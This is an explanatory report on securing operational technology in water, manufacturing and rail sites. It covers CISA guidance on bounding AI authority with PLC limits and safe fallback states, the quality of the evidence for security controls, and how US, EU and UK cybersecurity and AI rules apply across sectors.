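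CISA tells owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before using AI. If electricity is always cheapest at night, a timer may save almost as much money as an AI system and be far easier to test. Owners also have to consider whether their staff can maintain an AI system for years. The guidance all but rules out language models for safety decisions.

*What authority should the AI have?* At first, the waterworks can send readings to the AI without giving it a route back into the plant. CISA prefers this arrangement because attackers who compromise the AI service can't use it to enter the OT network. If the AI later needs to change something, the waterworks can let it choose set points between three and five metres and make the PLC reject anything else. The AI should also have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's.

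The guidance recommends human approval for an AI's critical actions and suggests handling its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for engineering changes. That procedure suits a proposal to replace a pump next month but is too slow for decisions made every five minutes. For those, the waterworks would have to approve the permitted range once and supervise the results. Operators also need an independent way to check the AI, such as a second gauge or the sound of the pump.

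*How should it test the AI?* Testing starts in simulation, then moves to real controllers that aren't running the process, and only then to the working plant. The waterworks should test the AI on dry summers, burst pipes and failed sensors, because almost any model will look good on ordinary days. It should also repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report known cases of improper advice and let the customer turn AI features on or off.

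*How does the plant return to a known safe state?* The owner sets a threshold at which ordinary automation takes over. For example, the PLC might return to its fixed set points if the AI's demand forecast is wrong by more than 15% for six hours, or if the AI stops responding for ten minutes. The PLC has to store these set points itself, since the plant may need them when it has lost contact with the AI. If every customer of a shared AI service did this, they would miss some cheap electricity during an outage, but their pumps would keep running.

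The 15% and the ten minutes are invented, because the guidance gives no values and no failure rates to calculate them from. A fixed threshold can also miss an attacker who shifts the forecast slowly. CISA acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mostly concern IT, and that methods for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for OT. The rules are reasonable engineering advice, but complying with them does not prove that an AI system is safe.

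### One set of controls at three sites

The table shows the same controls applied to a pumping station, a car factory's paint shop and a rail signalling centre. The paint shop has robots that spray car bodies, fans that remove flammable vapour and an oven that hardens the paint. The signalling centre has an interlocking, which is safety logic that prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes.

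| Control | Pumping station | Paint shop | Signalling centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Include mobile modems at unstaffed sites | Include robots and contractors' equipment | Include trackside equipment and radio links |
| Zones | Separate pumping from chlorine dosing | Separate robots, fans and oven | Separate the interlocking from train planning |
| Remote access | Often essential | Open for planned repairs | Keep suppliers out of the live interlocking |
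| Limit outside the main controller | Float switch cuts pump power | Hard-wired switch stops spraying if the fans fail | Interlocking refuses conflicting routes |
| Patching | One pump at a time | During a production break | After renewed safety approval |
| Use of AI | Choose pumping hours within fixed limits | Find flaws in finished paint | Suggest timetable changes |
| If staff suspect an intruder | Disconnect, then run locally | Stop spraying, keep the fans on, empty the oven | Hold new trains, bring moving ones to stations |
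| Manual fallback | Staff operate pumps at each site | Very limited | Slow running on spoken instructions |

The first three rows differ only in detail. One specialist could survey all three sites, find the outside connections and divide the networks, while local engineers explain what each device does. All three sites could also use the same password policy and remote-access broker.

The lower rows differ much more. An outsider who applied the pumping station's isolation plan to the paint shop might disconnect the fans and let vapour build up. At the signalling centre, an immediate stop is usually safe for the trains but could leave passengers in a tunnel for hours. CISA recommends agreeing such decisions beforehand. It suggests that a plant may be right to shut down if intruders have reached the safety network, but may choose to keep running if they have compromised only an engineering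 workstation disconnected from that network.

The best order of work also varies by site. The pumping station should probably start with its modem, because anyone on the internet might be able to reach it. The paint shop may gain more from separating its servers from the office network, where ransomware is likely to arrive. The signalling centre already has strong protection against collisions, so it may benefit most from backup control equipment that keeps trains moving.

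### How good the evidence is

The best-known figure for the value of monitoring comes from Dragos, which sells monitoring products. It reports that organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT took an average of 5 days to detect and contain ransomware in 2025, compared with 42 days across the industry. SecurityBrief describes the 42 days as average dwell time, which usually means the time before an intruder is noticed, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

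The 42-day average is also hard to reconcile with SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), whose respondents contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours. If ransomware followed that pattern, the other 40% of cases would have to average more than 100 days for the overall average to reach 42. SANS counted all kinds of incident and may have measured from a later starting point, which could explain part of the difference.

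Even if both of Dragos' figures measure the same thing, monitoring might not have shortened any incidents. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions by ransomware groups. Nine fail on their own after about 0.9 days, and the tenth takes 42 days to contain. With good monitoring, the company records all ten, and its average is 5 days. Without monitoring, it notices only the large one, and its average is 42 days. The real difference is probably less extreme than in this example, but Dragos would have to compare incidents of similar size to show how much time monitoring saves.

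Other comparisons give similar results and have similar problems. Hinton cites a survey by Honeywell, which sells industrial automation and security products. Among respondents who had an incident, 42% of those with a better view of their equipment were down for six hours or less, compared with 25% of the others. In the 2026 SANS survey, 46% of organisations that tested their plans every year and included OT in their recovery programmes expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are expectations, and Hinton reports that the data-protection company Cohesity found real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Organisations with good inventories and regular tests also tend to have more money and staff, which would help them recover anyway.

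On segmentation, the SANS Institute says intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-designed networks than in flat ones. This is useful testimony from people who investigate attacks, but it includes no numbers. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) reports that sites under security regulation had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. The survey had just over 330 respondents, and 22% reported an incident, so the comparison rests on roughly 73 organisations. Regulated sites may also differ from others in size and industry.

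Insurance claims could provide more reliable data, because insurers know what their clients lost and often ask about controls before selling a policy. But claims would miss most incidents. Hinton cites a survey by Claroty, another security company, in which under a quarter of respondents said an OT incident had led to an insurance claim. Insurers also usually rely on clients' own descriptions of their controls, and may turn away clients with the worst ones. A study of claims can therefore identify controls that go with smaller losses, but it will be hard to tell whether the control or the company's general carefulness reduced the loss.

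Comparisons within a single incident avoid some of these problems, since every target faces the same event. During the Polish attack, the operator interfaces with a different administrator password survived while the attackers wiped others, and a security product that used decoy files stopped a wiper that ordinary antivirus software had missed. In the Iberian blackout, the Portuguese phone company with large, widespread batteries kept far more customers connected than its competitors. These cases are good evidence for separate passwords, decoy files and backup power under those conditions, but weak evidence of how often the same controls would help elsewhere.

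The evidence for removing controllers from the internet is strong for a different reason. An intruder who depends on public scans to find a controller cannot attack one that does not respond, so no statistics are needed to show that removal blocks this route. Statistics would still help measure how many intruders then find another way in. The evidence for physical limits is similar, because engineers can command the dosing pump to its maximum and measure what comes out.

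The NCSC and CISA guidance cites no controlled comparison for any of its recommendations, and none of the surveys is a controlled comparison. In such a study, researchers would introduce a security control at some plants but not at similar ones, ideally chosen at random, then count incidents in both groups. This would be easiest where an integrator already plans to upgrade many customers over several years. The integrator could randomize the order of the upgrades and compare the plants it has upgraded with those still waiting.

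Such a trial could be fairly small if it counted all incidents. If 34% of plants have an incident each year, as in the 2026 SANS survey, researchers would need about 100 plants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a control that halves the rate. But only 13% of the incidents in that survey affected safety, which means about 4% of organisations have a safety incident each year. Researchers would need about 1,000 plants in each group to detect a control that halves that rate. A trial could therefore realistically measure whether better remote access prevents ordinary disruption long before it could measure whether it prevents safety incidents.

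## Do laws treat this as a common problem?

CISA and the NCSC recommend much the same controls to every industry, but owners can ignore the advice unless a law makes it binding. The United States writes most of its binding rules for one sector at a time. The European Union puts one set of duties on operators in 18 sectors, and a separate EU law covers makers of digital products, whoever buys them.

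### One sector at a time

Electricity has the most detailed American rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body under federal oversight, writes binding security standards for the high-voltage grid. Utilities rank their equipment by how much its loss would harm the grid, and the strictest standards apply to the highest-ranked equipment. Utilities must check for new patches for that equipment at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install a patch or plan how to reduce the risk without it. The second option suits a plant that can't install a patch until its next outage. Fines can exceed $1 million a day. The standards mostly leave out the local lines that deliver power to homes, which the states regulate.

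The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipelines and railways. It relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until the Colonial shutdown in May 2021. Within three weeks it ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, and in July it added technical requirements. The companies objected that some of the requirements came from office IT and could disrupt a pipeline. In 2022 TSA rewrote the order to specify results, such as keeping a pipeline running if the office network is compromised, and let each company propose its own methods. It issued similar directives for railways. TSA has to keep renewing these temporary directives, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

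An attempt to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems failed in 2023. In March the EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of OT during their regular inspections. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, joined by two associations of water utilities. They argued that the EPA had imposed a costly new duty through a memorandum, without the formal rulemaking process. The associations also doubted that sanitary inspectors could judge a network's security. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, so the court never decided whether the EPA had the authority.

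A 2018 law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their electronic systems every five years. About four in five American community water systems are too small for the requirement to apply. Food factories have no equivalent of NERC's standards.

*OT cyber policy* (2024), a paper from the Atlantic Council think tank, criticises US policy for its "tunnel vision" on specific events. The history supports this. Pipelines got binding cybersecurity rules after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and NERC's standards became enforceable under a 2005 law that followed the 2003 blackout.

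### America's unfinished reporting rule

Congress has ordered one duty that applies across sectors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 tells CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's April 2024 proposal would apply to an estimated 316,244 organisations in all 16 critical sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. The proposal sets no security standard, so a company could comply while leaving a controller connected to the internet with its factory password.

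CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, Mascellino writes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although TSA's directives also require pipelines and railways to report to it. Federal law did not require a water utility hacked in July 2026 to tell CISA.

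Much of the delay comes from disputes about scope and overlap. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). CISA held public meetings in June to hear more views (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Outsiders could not check his claim because the government had not released the text it sent to the White House (law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026).

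### One duty for many operators

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater, food production, chemicals and several kinds of manufacturing, including cars. It generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. Organisations it covers must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and prepare to keep operating during an incident. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

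A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 governments to finish theirs. The duty can also vary by sector, because the EU can add rules for just one. In 2024 it adopted a separate cybersecurity code for electricity companies that matter to cross-border power flows.

Britain has 12 regulators enforce a common duty. Its 2018 regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, separate regulators make sense because sectors use different technologies and face different threats. Energy, for example, depends more on OT than cloud computing does. But the government also concedes that uneven enforcement has left some sectors more vulnerable than others.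 The bill would therefore let a minister set priorities for all 12 regulators.

The bill would add data centres, companies that control large amounts of electrical demand, and medium and large firms that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers, which would let them address some common-mode risks at their source. Operators would have to report an incident within 24 hours and again within 72 hours. This would include intrusions that could cause disruption but had not yet done so. A British heat plant would probably have to report an intruder who copied its database of accounts, as one did in Poland five months before the December 2025 attack.

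Food and wastewater would still get only guidance. Manufacturing is not on the list either, so the bill would not automatically have covered Jaguar Land Rover. Ministers could add sectors later without a new act. The UK government expects the whole law to cost less than £150 million a year.

The bill was close to becoming law in late 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*). Most of its duties would start only after further regulations. In August the government floated a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). An October amendment deals with how AI security incidents occur (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).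 A House of Lords committee still found that the bill's "scope is limited" and asked ministers to widen it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

### Rules that follow the product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to almost any product that contains software and can connect to a network. A PLC has to meet the same requirements whether it ends up in a dairy or a substation. The manufacturer must ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and must check the components it buys from others. It must also supply free security updates for as long as customers can expect to use the product, normally at least five years.

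These duties apply to products sold from 11 December 2027. A reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers older products. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. It must also inform the affected users.

This law suits a repeated weakness best, because one manufacturer can remove a default password from every unit it makes. Its main limitation is the age of OT equipment. A controller sold in 2020 may run until 2035, and its manufacturer has no duty under the act to fix it. The law also relies heavily on manufacturers' assessments of their own products. The Commission originally proposed putting many industrial controllers in a group subject to stricter checks, but the final text left them out. Outside checks do not guarantee security either, since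 Forescout's 2022 study found weaknesses in certified products.

### AI as a safety component

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, Addleshaw Goddard lists six areas in which AI intended as a safety component is high-risk: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Food production is not among them. AI in railways and factory machines comes mainly under the safety laws for those products.

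An AI system can count as a safety component in two ways, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, which summarises draft guidelines from the Commission. Its purpose may be to prevent harm, as with a model that closes a gas valve when the pressure rises, or it may have another purpose but endanger people or property if it fails. For example, if a waterworks uses AI to choose its pumping hours, but the PLC rejects dangerous set points and a float switch can stop the pump, a failure might only waste electricity. The owner could then argue that the AI is not high-risk. That argument would be much weaker if the AI could overfill the tank.

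McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. The act's preamble also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, so an anomaly detector that only looks for intruders would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though false readings can fool it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

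The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make human oversight possible, keep logs, and protect the system against poisoned data and deceptive inputs. The operator must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. If the system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report this within two days.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). The European Parliament (2026) says the delay is meant to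 ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. Negotiators also agreed to remove overlapping rules for machinery (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). This change mostly affects factories.

The high-risk duties apply to each system separately, so ten utilities could all comply while depending on the same underlying model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, argues that a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it because so few companies make the models that other sectors use. To address that dependence directly, it asks the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and Congress to authorise minimum security standards for it.

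### One flawed controller, three owners

Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same PLC to a large power company, a food company with 300 employees, and a water utility with eight employees and 3,000 customers. A flaw in a networking component lets anyone who can reach the PLC stop it. In December 2026, attackers use the flaw against all three. The power company's PLC is in a major substation, and the European owners are in a country that has put NIS2 into national law.

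| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | No general duty to report or fix the flaw | Must report it within 24 hours; must fix it only in units sold from 11 December 2027 |
| Power company | Must report within an hour of confirming a reportable incident; must patch or plan around the flaw | Must warn the authorities within 24 hours and manage the risk |
| Food company | No federal duty to report to CISA or to fix the flaw | Same duties as the power company, with lighter supervision |
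| Water utility | No federal duty to report to CISA or to fix the flaw | Usually exempt, unless the national government includes it |

In the United States, the power company may be the only one of the three that reports the hack to the federal government. CIRCIA might not change much, because under CISA's 2024 proposal the food company would probably count as a small business and the water utility would fall below the threshold of 3,300 people. Other laws still protect the public. For instance, the water utility must warn its customers if their water may be unsafe, but it doesn't have to tell them that someone hacked a PLC.

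The European manufacturer's report could lead to a warning for all three owners, including the exempt water utility. But if an integrator bought and installed the PLC, the manufacturer may not know that the utility has it. The American power company has some protection through its contracts, because NERC requires power utilities to address the disclosure of flaws when they buy important equipment. A food company or a small utility can ask for the same terms but has less bargaining power. American buyers may also benefit from the European law if manufacturers find it cheaper to make one secure model for both markets than to make two.

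In both places, the owners pay for most of the repair, even if the patch is free. If testing, travel and a replacement PLC cost $20,000, a power company with a million customers could recover that at two cents each. The water utility would need nearly $17 from each of its roughly 1,200 households, and it may have several such controllers.

Fines on a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act go to the state, not to the owners of its products. New EU liability rules treat software sold after 9 December 2026 as a product, but only individuals can claim compensation under them. A householder whose home flooded might have a claim, but the water utility would have to rely on its contract or ordinary national law.

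### What common rules gain and lose

The main argument for common rules is that an attacker can use the same flaw wherever the law leaves a gap, as the food company and the water utility illustrate. Common reporting could also reveal attacks that cross sectors. If the law had required factories to report to the same agency as waterworks in July 2026, the government might have learned months earlier that the hacks extended beyond water, but only if the factories had noticed the changes to their settings.

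The case for sector rules is that an order that is sensible in one plant can be dangerous in another. TSA had to rewrite its pipeline directive within a year, even though it was regulating a single industry. A rule for all industries would have to be vaguer, such as "manage your risks", or regulators would make the same mistake more often. The Atlantic Council (2024) criticises America's piecemeal policy, but also calls cybersecurity "inherently subjective" because owners' circumstances differ. Sector regulators can also employ people who understand the process, although British experience suggests some regulators will do the job much better than others.

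The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of rules. Regulators can set a deadline for reporting an intrusion or ban default passwords without knowing much about the industrial process, but they need to know a great deal about it to write a rule about when to shut down. This is why the EU can have both NIS2 and a separate code for electricity.

Some businesses accept that industries share the problem but want no new obligations. *US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in May 2026, American trade associations from energy, finance, healthcare and other industries asked the government to coordinate a response to AI-enabled attacks. They argued that cyber risk connects all these sectors, but proposed voluntary practices. Such practices are quicker to change than laws, but owners who don't know they are exposed are unlikely to adopt them.

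#### The OT Cybersecurity Coalition's proposals

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an American industry group, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in its report of 17 November 2026, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its recommendations cover basic security, AI-enabled defence in OT, and resilience during disruptions. They include stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old equipment that owners cannot patch, and more money for poorly funded operators, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The extra money would help the small water utility more than a reporting rule would.

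In October the coalition had asked CISA for a binding directive on the OT in federal buildings, such as heating and access controls. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that only 7 of 22 civilian agencies in a government audit had completed an inventory that was due in September 2024. This suggests that a requirement achieves little unless someone enforces it. The directive would not bind private companies or local utilities, though the coalition thinks it would influence them.

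The coalition's members have a commercial interest in these proposals. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022, and all five sell security products for OT. Rules that require inventories and monitoring would bring them customers, and grants to small utilities would help those customers pay. However, secure-by-design requirements could raise costs for Honeywell, which also makes industrial controllers, and changing a default password doesn't require buying anything.

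John Strand, who owns the security-testing firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was good but 15 or 20 years late. He objected that policymakers underestimate the problem of old equipment. Owners can't easily replace some systems, and even isolating them from the rest of the network can interrupt an essential service. Many plants rely on a complicated set of workarounds to keep such systems safe, so their owners could not quickly comply with a law that simply told them to segment their networks or replace unsupported controllers.
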